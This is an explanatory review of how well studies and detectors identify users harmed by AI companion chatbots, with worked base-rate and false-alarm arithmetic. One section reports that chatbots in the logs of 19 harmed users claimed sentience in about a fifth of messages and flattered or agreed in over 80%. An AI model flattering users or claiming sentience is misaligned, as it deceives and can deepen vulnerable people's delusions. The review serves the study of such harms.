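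The researchers sorted the participants by their starting depression, loneliness and social anxiety into a healthy group of 57, an anxious group of 12, a mildly distressed group of 10, and a group of 23 who scored high on all three. Mood tended to rise over the day's chats in all four groups, though in the anxious group the rise could be due to chance. Over the first week, depression scores fell in the mildly distressed group and the group that scored high on all three, but didn't change significantly in the other two.

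This looks as if companions help distressed users more than healthy ones. But a group chosen for its high scores will usually score lower the next time, with or without a chatbot, because some of its members were having an unusually bad week when they first answered. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and its expected size is

expected fall = (1 − *r*) × (group's average − everyone's average)

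where *r* is the correlation between scores a week apart. If *r* is 0.8 and the group averages 14 in a sample that averages 6, its score should fall by 0.2 × 8, or 1.6 points, without any treatment. Deng and colleagues had no comparison group that went without the companion, so they couldn't separate this from a real benefit.

They also report that depression rose again in the mildly distressed group once the chatting stopped, and present this as a warning about short-lived relief. They give a p-value of 0.040 for this rise, but their z-score of 1.05 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29. The size of the trend they report is consistent with the z-score, so the p-value is probably the error, and a rise like this among ten people could easily be chance.

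The anxious group's mood declined over the first six days, but the test for this used only six daily averages from 12 people. The researchers also tested different stretches of days for different groups, which makes it easier to find a trend by chance. The study's mood reports are still valuable because 21 reports per person are enough to start comparing a person's good and bad days, but the study has no mood reports from days without the companion.

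The rise in mood during a chat agrees with *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2026), which found over the course of a week that people felt momentary relief from loneliness after using an AI companion. This finding and the finding that two weeks without AI also reduced loneliness can both be true, because a chatbot may comfort someone for an evening and still leave her lonelier by the end of the month if she stops calling her friends. A model trained on mood right after a conversation could then classify this harmful use as healthy.

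### Counting the people who got worse

Luettgau and colleagues compared averages and also counted how many people deteriorated, which more trials should do. They measured depression with the PHQ-2 and anxiety with the GAD-2, two-question questionnaires that are each scored from 0 to 6. They counted a person as worse if the score rose from below 3 to 3 or more between the first session and the follow-up. In a separate count, they used a rise of at least 2 points over the same period.

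About 6% to 8% of people got worse in each group, whether they received advice or talked about hobbies. Without the hobby group, a reader could easily have concluded that advice from a chatbot harms about 7% of people.

Equal rates don't show that the advice harmed nobody, however. Some people may get worse only if they receive the advice, and others only if they don't. The two groups' rates differ by

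rate with advice − rate without = share harmed − share protected

If both rates are 7%, the share harmed must equal the share protected, but each could be anything from 0% to 7%. At 0%, the same people would have got worse whichever conversation they had. At 7%, the advice harmed 7% of people and protected a different 7%. More data on these two rates would not show where in this range the true share lies.

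The advice could also have pushed a few people in every hundred over the threshold without the trial detecting it. If the nine groups were equal in size, about 256 people talked about hobbies, and the margin of error for the difference in rates is a little over 3 percentage points.

The trial by Luettgau and colleagues also tested only mild exposure, because each participant had one short conversation and a filter caught potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. The hobby group talked to a chatbot too, so the trial compared two kinds of chatbot conversation. The results can't be generalized to people who confide in a companion chatbot every night for a year.

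### What would show who was harmed?

Suppose Joan, the bus driver whose sister died, is given the chatbot in a trial, and her PHQ-8 score rises from 11 to 17. The comparison group shows how much people's scores change on average without the chatbot, but not how much hers would have changed.

A trial with one measurement before and one after can sometimes reveal that effects differ, even if it can't show for whom. The spread of the scores contains a clue:

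variance with chatbot = variance without + variance of effects + 2 × covariance of effects with scores without

For Dev, Ella, Finn and Gita, this works out as 2.5 + 6 + 2 × 1 = 10.5. The chatbot makes their scores much more spread out, and in a large trial a difference like this would be good evidence that people react differently. But an unchanged spread wouldn't show that people react alike. If a chatbot helps the most depressed users and harms the happiest ones, the last term is negative and can cancel the one before it, so the spread stays the same even though the effects vary a great deal.

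To estimate the effect on Joan, researchers could run a repeated crossover trial, in which each participant goes through several pairs of periods, one with the chatbot and one without it, in random order. Each of Joan's pairs gives one estimate of the effect on her, and the random order keeps her bad weeks from systematically coinciding with chatbot use. If one pair suggests harm and the next suggests benefit, the first result was probably noise.

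The number of pairs needed depends on how much people's true effects differ compared with the noise in a single pair:

reliability = *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *v* ÷ *K*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the true effects, *v* is the variance of the noise in one pair, and *K* is the number of pairs. As before, reliability is the share of the variation between people that is real. With *v* set to 1, the formula gives:

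| Pairs per person | Reliability if *s* = 0.3 | Reliability if *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 44 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Researchers can learn almost nothing about an individual from a single pair of periods, one with the chatbot and one without. For an outcome that changes quickly, such as mood the next morning, each period could last a day, and 44 pairs would take about three months. Loneliness changes much more slowly. In the abstention trial, the difference was still there two weeks after people could use AI again, so one period would affect the next. With two-week periods, 44 pairs would take more than three years, even without gaps to let the effects fade. Researchers also could not ethically keep switching a chatbot on and off for a user who was becoming delusional.

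Experience sampling is easier to arrange, because people keep using the chatbot as usual. It can show whether Joan's mood usually falls after a long conversation or had fallen before she opened the app. But if she chats on evenings when something has upset her, the chatbot will look harmful even if it helps her. Combining the two methods would avoid this problem. For example, researchers could switch off a companion's affectionate style on random days and ask about mood every evening. The abstention trial partly combined them by giving both groups eleven daily surveys on mood, socializing and work, but each person had only one assigned stretch without AI.

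Without estimates of how a chatbot affects each person, it is very hard to identify the people it is harming. To train a model to do this, researchers would need examples of people the chatbot is known to have harmed, and none of these studies provides any.

Subgroup effects are a more realistic target. A company could randomly vary some feature of its chatbot, such as reminders to take a break, and train a model to predict which kinds of users do better with it. The difference between the effects in two halves of a sample has twice the margin of error of the average effect, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes about four times as many participants. The abstention trial only just detected its effect on loneliness with 625 people, so one such comparison would probably need about 2,500, and a model that uses dozens of user characteristics would need far more. A company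 with a billion users could recruit that many people much more easily than a university team could.

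## How well do pooled models find distressed or dependent users in chat logs?

In 2026, two research teams tested whether a pooled model could infer people's scores on a depression questionnaire from their chatbot conversations. The model did only slightly better than guessing on ordinary ChatGPT histories, but it ranked users well on conversations from an app for talking about mental health. The evidence on dependence is more limited, because the studies either compare groups of users or test software against annotators' opinions.

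### Two tests on depression

Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, recruited 766 adults in the United States, Britain and Canada through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. The participants shared their ChatGPT histories, 187,093 conversations in all, and filled in the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire, on which 195 of them (25.5%) scored 10 or more.

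On average, these 195 people had 14.2% of their ChatGPT conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others. Mental health was the topic of 5.7% of their conversations, compared with 3.1%. They also used words like "I" and "me" more often, which earlier research on social media had linked to depression.

The researchers then built models to predict from language alone who was above the cut-off. They counted single words, words in categories such as anxiety or work, and groups of words that form a topic, in the users' messages, in ChatGPT's replies, and in both together. The best of the nine resulting combinations used word categories in the users' messages and had an AUROC of 0.591. With this many people, the margin of error is about 0.05 either way, so the model probably beats guessing, but not by much.

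The model flagged about 279 participants, of whom 95 (34.1%) were affected. Those 95 were 48.7% of all affected participants. A random selection of 279 participants would have included about 71 who were affected. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the model is too weak for screening.

A better model might predict more accurately from the same logs. This one, for example, had no information about the time of day. The formula used earlier for time on Facebook gives an AUROC of about 0.60 for the share of late-night conversations alone. The formula assumes bell curves, and late-night use is probably more lopsided, so the true figure could be lower. A model that combines timing with language would still be worth testing.

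The histories also covered a median of 13 active months, while the PHQ-8 asks about the past two weeks, so participants may have written much of the text when they felt quite different. When the researchers repeated their group comparisons using only the last 14 days, most of the differences remained. But 128 participants had no conversations in that period, and the others typically had seven. A company trying to judge a light user's current mood would therefore have very little text to use.

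Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) report the more successful test in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*. They studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. All the researchers work for the company and own shares in it. Their sample was 3,953 people who filled in the PHQ-9 before their first conversation with Ash and then exchanged at least 10 messages with it in the first week.

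The researchers started with Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available language model with 27 billion parameters. They replaced its last step, which normally chooses the next word, with one that outputs an estimated PHQ-9 score, and trained the model on conversations from 3,111 users.

Few of these users had low scores, so the researchers added 2,413 people who had never filled in the questionnaire and used software to estimate their scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 picked out 521 people who seemed to have mild symptoms or none, and earlier versions of the team's own model scored the other 1,892.

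The final model had an AUROC of 0.88 on 422 held-out users. Its estimates differed from the true score by 4 points on average, compared with about 5 points if it had guessed the average score for everyone.

| | ChatGPT histories | Ash conversations |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 766 | 422 |
| Text per person | median of 106 conversations over 13 active months | median of 80 messages in one week |
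| Questionnaire | PHQ-8, after most of the conversations | PHQ-9, before the first conversation |
| Share scoring 10 or more | 25% | 80% |
| Method | word counts | fine-tuned language model |
| AUROC | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 0.68 (calculated from the published figures) | 0.64 |
| Positive predictive value | 34% | 91% |

### Why did the Ash model do so much better?

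The biggest reason is probably that Ash's users came to discuss their mood, sleep and worries, while even the more depressed ChatGPT users spent about 94% of their conversations on something other than mental health. Other everyday writing gives similarly weak results. Tieleman and colleagues cite a study of Instagram posts with an AUROC of 0.63, and studies of Facebook posts and text messages in which predicted and reported depression correlated at 0.29 to 0.39, compared with 0.67 for Ash.

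People also reveal little about themselves to ChatGPT. Sehgal and colleagues used software to rate how much users disclosed, on a scale where 1 means no personal information and 2 means minimal personal information. The more depressed participants averaged 1.71, even though half of the rated conversations were about health. Ash's users had also just answered nine questions about their symptoms, which may have prompted them to mention those symptoms.

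The method must have mattered too. A program that counts words treats "I can't sleep" and "the baby won't sleep" as nearly the same, while a language model can use the rest of the sentence. The Ash model was also trained on data from several times as many people. But the Instagram and Facebook studies also used older methods, so their weak results could be due to the method, the text or both. To find out, researchers could run word counts on the Ash conversations and a fine-tuned language model on the ChatGPT histories.

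Some of the Ash model's accuracy could come from the chatbot's replies, which were also part of its input. If Ash responds differently to people who have reported severe symptoms, the model could partly predict severity from those replies. Tieleman and colleagues mention that many models trained on a well-known set of clinical interviews had learned from the interviewer's scripted questions rather than from what the patients said. They did not compare their model with one trained on users' messages alone.

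The samples also differ, but the share of affected people can't by itself explain the gap, because AUROC doesn't depend on that share. It does depend on how ill the affected people are, because someone with a score of 22 is easier to recognize than someone with a score of 11. Among Ash users above the cut-off, 39% scored 20 or more, but most of those below it scored between 5 and 9, which makes them hard to tell apart from mild cases.

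Positive predictive value depends on the share of people who are affected. Flagging all 422 test users would have been right 80% of the time, so the model's 91% is an improvement of only 11 percentage points.

### Moving the Ash model to ordinary users

Suppose a company ran the Ash model on 1,000 people like those in the ChatGPT study, and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. About 255 of the people would be affected and 745 would not.

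- Affected people flagged: 0.92 × 255 = 235
- Unaffected people flagged: (1 − 0.64) × 745 = 268
- Positive predictive value: 235 ÷ (235 + 268) = 47%

The model would flag half of all users, and slightly more than half of those flags would be wrong. The share of wrong flags would be even larger on a platform where fewer than a quarter of users are affected.

The real result would probably be worse than 47%, because the model was trained on people describing their feelings and would now be applied to text that includes recipes and computer code. When a text contains little relevant information, a model tends to predict scores close to the average of its training data. That average was 16 among Ash's users, well above the cut-off, so the model might flag many people because they never mention their mood. The company could raise the threshold, but then the model would miss more of the affected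 users, who often don't mention their mood either.

The specificity of 0.64 is also uncertain, because only 83 of the 422 test users scored below 10. Its margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and that alone would put the 47% anywhere from 41% to 55%. The model was especially poor at recognizing people who were well. Of the 29 test users who scored 4 or less, it placed one in the right range and gave 10 a score in the moderate range or above.

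A model can also work for some groups of users and fail for others. In one of the Facebook studies that Tieleman and colleagues cite, the predictions of a model trained on posts by White participants correlated with depression at 0.39 among White participants but only 0.13 among Black participants. Tieleman and colleagues acknowledge that wider use of their own model would require results for different groups.

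The model may be better than its specificity suggests, because some of the questionnaire scores may be wrong. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to compare 750 transcripts with the users' answers, and it rated 10% of the transcripts as contradicting the score. Among people with scores of 4 or less, this rose to 33%, and a quarter of that group had answered zero to every question. Some may have clicked through the questionnaire to get to the chatbot. If so, a few of the model's apparent false alarms were correct. But Claude is also a language model and read the same text, so it could be making the same mistakes.

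### Emotional conversations on ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked for signs of dependence on ChatGPT itself. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, report on the four-week trial covered in the previous section and on a separate analysis of over 3 million real conversations. (OpenAI describes the platform analysis as covering nearly 40 million interactions. The paper counts about 36 million automated classifications, because the software checked each conversation for many things.)

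The software consists of 25 classifiers. Each one gives a language model a conversation and a question, such as whether the chatbot called the user "honey" or "sweetie", and the model answers yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers run first, checking for loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. If one gets a yes, the software runs the narrower classifiers linked to it, which check for things like affectionate language or requests for support.

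Running the broad classifiers first saves a lot of computing, but the narrower ones are never run on conversations that the broad ones miss. The researchers checked each classifier against a small set of example conversations. To protect privacy, no human read the platform conversations, so nobody knows how often the classifiers were wrong about real users.

The researchers also surveyed users about their views of ChatGPT. About 400 respondents held at least 80% of their conversations in English, which the classifiers required. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers in a larger share of their conversations. The labels therefore reflect something that users notice themselves. But people can consider ChatGPT a friend without depending on it, and a difference between group averages doesn't show how well the labels would identify individuals.

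The trial is more informative about dependence because its participants filled in questionnaires about their dependence. People who were lonelier at the start had more emotional conversations, but Phang and colleagues did not see a similar pattern for people who started with higher emotional dependence or problematic use. This suggests that counting emotional conversations may be a poor way to detect dependence.

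Time spent with the chatbot was a better indicator, since heavier users had worse outcomes, but it would still predict individual outcomes poorly. Its correlation with the change in socializing was −0.22, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in that change.

Emotional use was concentrated in a few people. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. A company could easily find these few. It would still have to find out whether they were harmed, because someone could talk to ChatGPT about her grief every night and still be coping well.

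The researchers also followed heavy users over time. For each person with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group of users had rising ones.

Some of these trends may mean very little. People entered the study on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode, so many joined at a peak. If their conversations were also unusually emotional then, regression to the mean would produce a falling trend. With as few as 14 days of data, some trends will also rise by chance. Where a rise was real, Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in the person's life had caused it.

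### Who donates their conversations?

University researchers usually depend on people who volunteer their logs, and volunteers can differ from other users in ways that affect the results. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, could check this because they surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, of whom 237 also donated their conversations. (*Living with AI Companions*, the one-year follow-up, is a separate paper.)

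The researchers measured companionship in three ways. When asked for their main reason for using the chatbots, 11.8% of users chose companionship, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "partner" when describing the relationship in their own words. Software found at least one companionship conversation in the logs of 92.9% of the users who donated them. Depending on which measure is used as the label, a model that detects "companionship users" could therefore have to identify about one user in eight or nearly all of them.

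All three measures were associated with lower wellbeing. The result for the logs suggests that the content of the conversations contains some information about users' wellbeing, but the researchers did not test whether they could predict the wellbeing of new people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) announced the study's publication in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The headline goes beyond the evidence, since a single survey can't show that anyone's loneliness got worse.

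The donors differed from typical users. According to a table in the supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, people with lower wellbeing and people who confided more in the chatbots were more likely to donate. Heavier users were less likely to donate, with 43% lower odds for each increase of about one standard deviation in intensity of use. The supplement's text states the opposite, that donors used the chatbots more intensively, but the table and its caption agree, so the text is probably wrong.

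This selection can make a model look more accurate than it is. If donors confide more than other users, their conversations contain more clues about their wellbeing, and a model tested on them will do worse on everyone else. The missing heavy users matter too, because they are the people a company would most want to check.

Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman model, which estimates who is likely to donate their chat logs and adjusts the main result to account for it. This correction works best when at least one variable affects donating but has no direct effect on wellbeing. They predicted donation from age, gender, relationship status and length of use, all of which also appear in the wellbeing model. The correction therefore relies heavily on assumptions about normal distributions that nobody can check.

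Everyone in the ChatGPT study had donated their chat history, so its results could have the same problem. A company avoids this problem with logs because it already holds everyone's, but it has questionnaire answers only from people who choose to give them. Ash's makers report that most of their users never completed the PHQ-9.

### Detecting overreliance as annotators see it

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, built software to detect emotional overreliance on AI companions. They used conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. Five of the researchers read the transcripts and marked 14 types of behaviour, such as users treating the chatbot as a real companion, letting it settle emotional questions, or saying they need nobody else. They kept a label if most of the readers agreed on it. They also marked visible harms, such as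 distress that the chatbot had caused or made worse.

The researchers then had three open language models look for the same behaviours. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and instructions met their standard, an F1 score of at least 0.70. (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number from 0 to 1.) The researchers tried many combinations and reported the best for each behaviour, so scores would probably be somewhat lower on new conversations.

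Nguyen and colleagues also tested the models on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour. The behaviours are much rarer in real conversations, so a much larger share of flags would be false alarms. For example, a detector that finds 80% of the relevant messages and is right in 80% of its flags at the one-in-five ratio wrongly flags 5% of the other messages. If only one message in a hundred shows the behaviour, 10,000 messages will contain 100 relevant ones. The detector will find 80 of these and also flag 495 others, so only 14% of its flags will be right. The real figure might be higher, because the researchers deliberately made half of their negative examples difficult. They warn that their scores do not apply to natural conversations.

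A more basic limitation is that the detector is trained to reproduce the annotators' labels, which may be wrong about the users even though the annotators agreed with one another fairly well. The original survey asked these users about their attachment to the chatbot, but the researchers compared the detector's output only with the labels. The most widespread behaviour was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion. One example is a user who asked it for stories about its life as a spy, which could be a sign of dependence or just a bit of fun.

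At least one of the 14 overreliance behaviours appeared in 72 of the 114 transcripts (63.2%), but visible harm appeared in only 12 (10.5%). Even if all 12 were among the 72, five out of six people with signs of overreliance showed no harm in their conversations. Some of the overlap between overreliance and harm comes from the definitions, because "emotional dependence" counts as an overreliance behaviour and "dependency" counts as a harm, so a single message can easily receive both labels. Nguyen and colleagues say their results do not establish that the behaviours cause harm or reliably predict it.

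Some forms of dependence may not be visible in the text. The models completely failed to detect compulsive returning to the chatbot, though the annotators had found only one instance of it. Telemetry should be better at showing that someone opens an app 40 times a day.

The researchers also removed 41 transcripts that consisted entirely of role-play, because a character's feelings aren't necessarily the user's. Zhang and colleagues found romantic or intimate role-play in 68% of donated Character.AI sessions. A company would need software to tell fiction from real feeling before it could use such a detector, and users often mix the two.

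### Why nineteen harmed users are not enough

In the studies so far, severe harm was rare or absent. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead collected logs from 19 people who had reportedly been harmed by chatbot use. Many came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. One user died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

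The logs contain 391,562 messages. The researchers used a language model to label them and found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and flattered or readily agreed with the user in more than 80%. Declarations of romantic interest tended to come before much longer conversations. These findings describe what happens during a delusional spiral, and a company could use them to decide what its chatbot should stop doing.

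They can't be used to predict who will become delusional, because the study has no comparison group. The researchers even left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. To judge how much a warning sign should raise concern, one needs to know how often it appears in people who are fine:

odds of harm with the sign = odds of harm overall × (share of harmed users with the sign ÷ share of unharmed users with the sign)

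Suppose one heavy user in 1,000 becomes delusional, and a chatbot claimed to be sentient in every one of those cases. If it also makes this claim to half of the unharmed heavy users, a heavy user who has seen the claim has about a 1 in 500 risk of becoming delusional. If it makes the claim to just 1% of them, the risk is about 1 in 11, but the 19 logs would look the same in both cases.

Moore and colleagues say they aimed to describe these conversations, not to detect them. To predict delusions, researchers would need logs from many similar users who did not become delusional, and they could use only messages sent before the delusion began. Otherwise a model would learn to recognize people who are already delusional.

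### Detecting symptoms is not forecasting harm

The depression studies have the same timing problem. The ChatGPT participants filled in their questionnaire after most of the conversations the model analyzed. Ash's users filled it in before they first used the app, so the Ash model estimates how depressed people were when they started. It can't show whether talking to Ash made them better or worse.

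None of these studies tested whether a model can forecast who will get worse. To do that, researchers would collect a month of logs from people who are well, give them the questionnaire again three months later, and check whether the model had picked out those who got worse. All of the studies address the first of the three tasks, finding who is unwell, except for the trend lines on ChatGPT, which track a person's conversations but not their wellbeing.

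Tieleman and colleagues suggest that their model could one day give early warning when someone deteriorates. But they note that clinicians generally regard a change of 5 points on the PHQ-9 as meaningful, and the model's average error is 4 points. If its errors in two separate weeks were independent, the error in the estimated change would be about √2 × 4 = 5.7 points, nearly as large as the six-point rise of Joan, the bus driver.

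The errors may not be independent, though. If a model's estimate for one person is off by the same amount every week, the error cancels out when one week is subtracted from another. Researchers could measure how far this happens by giving the same users repeated questionnaires.

### Would it be better to ask?

These models try to predict answers that people could give directly in a questionnaire taking a few minutes. Asking has worked well elsewhere, as with the two short questions in the Australian gambling study. In the Character.AI survey, a model based on intensity of use, companionship and personal background accounted for 14% of the variation in wellbeing. This rose to 27% when Zhang and colleagues replaced companionship with the size of people's close social networks. Part of that gain arises because their wellbeing measure includes questions on loneliness and social support, which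 overlap with network size.

The main argument for using chat logs is that people stop answering questionnaires. Tieleman and colleagues cite a review of eight digital health studies with over 100,000 participants, half of whom dropped out within about five and a half days. In another study they cite, people who were more depressed at the start were more likely to leave early. A questionnaire would then miss many of the people it was meant to find, while a model could still analyze their conversations for as long as they kept chatting. People might also answer less honestly if they thought the company would restrict their account for a high score.

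For a general chatbot, asking users directly still looks better than relying on a model, on current evidence. A company could use a model to choose whom to ask, but that would save little. Based on the Ash model's figures, it would question half of all users and miss 8% of the affected ones, while the ChatGPT model's figures imply questioning just over a third of users and missing half of the affected ones. Offering everyone the questionnaire would take only two or three times as many invitations, and no software would have to analyze anyone's conversations.

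## How many false alarms would a platform raise, and what could it do with them?

A questionnaire is too slow to help someone in immediate danger, so chatbot companies also run software that scans conversations for signs of a crisis. Few users show such signs in any one week, so most of the software's alarms can be false even if it seldom makes a mistake.

### From the base rate to the share of correct flags

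A detector's positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on its sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate. The correctly flagged share of all users is sensitivity × base rate. The wrongly flagged share is (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate). Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

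OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), the company put its weekly users at 1.2 billion. If the rate has stayed the same, 1.8 million weekly users show these signs. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, which is better than any model in the previous section.

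- Affected users flagged: 0.90 × 1.8 million = 1.62 million
- Unaffected users flagged: 0.01 × 1,198.2 million = 11.98 million
- Positive predictive value: 1.62 ÷ (1.62 + 11.98) = 12%

Even if the detector found every affected user, the share of flags that are right would rise only from 12% to 13%, because nearly all the errors come from the huge unaffected group. For half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 1.62 million people, which requires a specificity of about 99.87%.

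The same detector's alarms would be correct much more often for a common condition. The table shows the positive predictive value at four base rates, two from OpenAI's estimates and two from studies covered earlier, with sensitivity held at 0.90.

| Condition | Base rate | Specificity 90% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania, ChatGPT users | 0.07% | 0.6% | 6% | 39% |
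| Heightened attachment, ChatGPT users | 0.15% | 1.3% | 12% | 57% |
| Problematic use, Facebook users | 3.1% | 22% | 74% | 97% |
| PHQ-8 of 10 or more, ChatGPT history donors | 25.5% | 75% | 97% | over 99% |

A detector needs an AUROC of about 0.995 to reach a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, according to the bell-curve formula used earlier for time on Facebook. The Ash model from the previous section had an AUROC of 0.88. A detector with the same AUROC for attached users would find only about a quarter of the affected users if it flagged 1% of unaffected ones. It would raise 12 million false alarms a week while finding some 460,000 affected people and missing 1.3 million.

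False alarms also accumulate if the detector runs every week. With a specificity of 0.99 and errors that are independent from week to week, 41% of unaffected users would get at least one false flag within a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). But errors would probably recur for the same people, such as someone writing a romance novel with the chatbot, so fewer users would be falsely flagged, but some would be flagged dozens of times.

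### How reliable is the 0.15%?

The 0.15% figure is an estimate from automated detection, and OpenAI warned that it could change materially as its methods improve. OpenAI also acknowledged that finding a useful share of such rare conversations means accepting some false positives, but it published no error rates with the estimate.

These error rates matter a great deal, because the share of users that software flags is not the share who are affected:

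share flagged = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

Suppose the 0.15% is the share of users the software flags. If it finds 90% of affected users and wrongly flags one unaffected user in 1,000, the share of users actually affected is about 0.06%, and nearly two thirds of the flags are false. If it finds only half of the affected users but never flags anyone wrongly, the share is 0.30%. On a platform with 1.2 billion users, about 700,000 people would be affected in the first case and 3.6 million in the second.

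Heightened attachment does not always mean harm, so fewer than 12% of the flags in the example would be for users whom the chatbot is harming.

### What suicide prediction has found

Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, trace psychiatric warnings about this arithmetic back to the 1950s. They quote a calculation for an almost perfect test, with a sensitivity and specificity of 99%. In a group with a suicide rate of 20%, 96% of the test's positive results would be correct. In the whole US population, where the rate is 13 in 100,000, only 1.3% would be.

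*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies of models that predict suicide or self-harm serious enough for hospital treatment. In studies that followed groups of people over time, the models for suicide flagged 45% of the people who died by suicide (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 95% of the people who did not (specificity). About 6% of the flags for suicide were correct, as were 17% of the flags for self-harm.

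Some published results look much better because of how researchers chose the participants. For self-harm, the pooled AUROC was 0.80 in studies that followed whole groups, but 0.93 in studies that compared known cases with a chosen set of controls. The second kind of study may include as many cases as controls, and a positive predictive value calculated at that 50% base rate is of little use for estimating the value in a hospital, and even less for a chatbot. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, and concluded that machine learning predicts no better than older risk questionnaires.

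The problem gets worse over short periods, which matter most in a crisis. Teismann and colleagues gave the example of a test with a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%, used on patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital. For each correct prediction, it would raise about 77 false alarms over a year, about 660 over a week and about 4,600 over a single day. The number rises because fewer people die in a shorter period, while the test flags just as many. The example assumes that the test is equally accurate over every period. A test built to spot danger in the next few hours might do better, but it would have to be many times better to make up for the lower base rate.

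Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, think this pessimism has gone too far. They reviewed 167 models and found that only 14 had been tested on other data, but five of these held up well. In tests on other data, the median C index (equivalent to AUROC for yes-or-no outcomes) was 0.81, so the typical model ranked patients about as well as models in other areas of medicine do. Clinicians with too few appointments have to decide who comes first, and without a model they rely on their own judgement, which is also poor. Teismann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians had rated 70% of the patients who later harmed themselves as not at risk.

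The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A model can rank patients well and correctly estimate that one of them has a 2% risk of dying, yet 98 out of 100 such patients will not die. *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide* describes new versions of one of the five models, for people with schizophrenia-spectrum or bipolar disorders. The new versions predicted risks that closely matched the real ones, but their positive predictive values were low at every threshold. An accurate estimate of a low risk can help a clinic decide whom to see this week, but it can't justify a drastic step that only makes sense if the patient would otherwise die.

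Clinics also start with people who are already ill. In one study that Spittal and colleagues cite, the 5% of mental health patients with the highest predicted risk accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. A general chatbot serves everyone. But according to *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction*, the models with reasonable results were built for narrow groups, such as veterans or people with chronic psychiatric conditions, and no score yet works for all patients.

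### Detecting a crisis is easier than predicting a death

A crisis detector in a chatbot has an easier task than these models because it looks for signs in what someone is writing now. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the same share as for heightened attachment. That would again be 1.8 million of 1.2 billion users. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at the US rate, about 3,000 would die each week. Even if all 3,000 were among the 1.8 million, about 599 of every 600 people with explicit signs would survive the week.

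These people still need a response, since someone who is planning suicide is suffering whether or not they go through with it. Teismann and colleagues describe a "severity-based" approach, in which a clinician responds to the thoughts and plans a person already has instead of forecasting what they will do. By this standard, flagging a user who is planning suicide is correct even if the user survives, but flagging a novelist for writing about a suicidal character is still a false alarm.

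The text of a conversation can reveal suicidal thoughts that the user has told nobody else about. According to Teismann and colleagues, 50% to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour don't disclose them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT but not in her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

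But other users will say nothing to the chatbot either. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) warn in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. The psychiatrists among them note that their highest-risk patients sometimes say the least, while a patient with very disordered thoughts may be no danger to anyone.

### Matching the response to the error rate

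Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the company does after a flag. Ignoring the costs of running the system, a response does more good than harm if

benefit to a correctly flagged user × positive predictive value > harm to a wrongly flagged user × (1 − positive predictive value)

If about 12% of flags are correct, a platform raises about 7.4 false alarms for each correct flag. To avoid doing more harm than good overall, its response to a flag must help an affected user at least 7.4 times as much as it hurts an unaffected one.

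A reminder to take a break easily passes this test if it helps at all, because the novelist can dismiss it in a second or two. A link to a helpline is little more disruptive. But people who see these messages too often may stop reading them. Clinicians already have this problem with suicide-risk software. *Navigating extreme class imbalance* calls it alert fatigue.

A message to a relative is much harder to justify. It may reveal something the user wanted to keep private, and the relative may be the person the user is afraid of. Sending the police to someone's home can be frightening or dangerous. With a positive predictive value of 12%, about seven of every eight visits would be to people who didn't have the problem the detector flagged.

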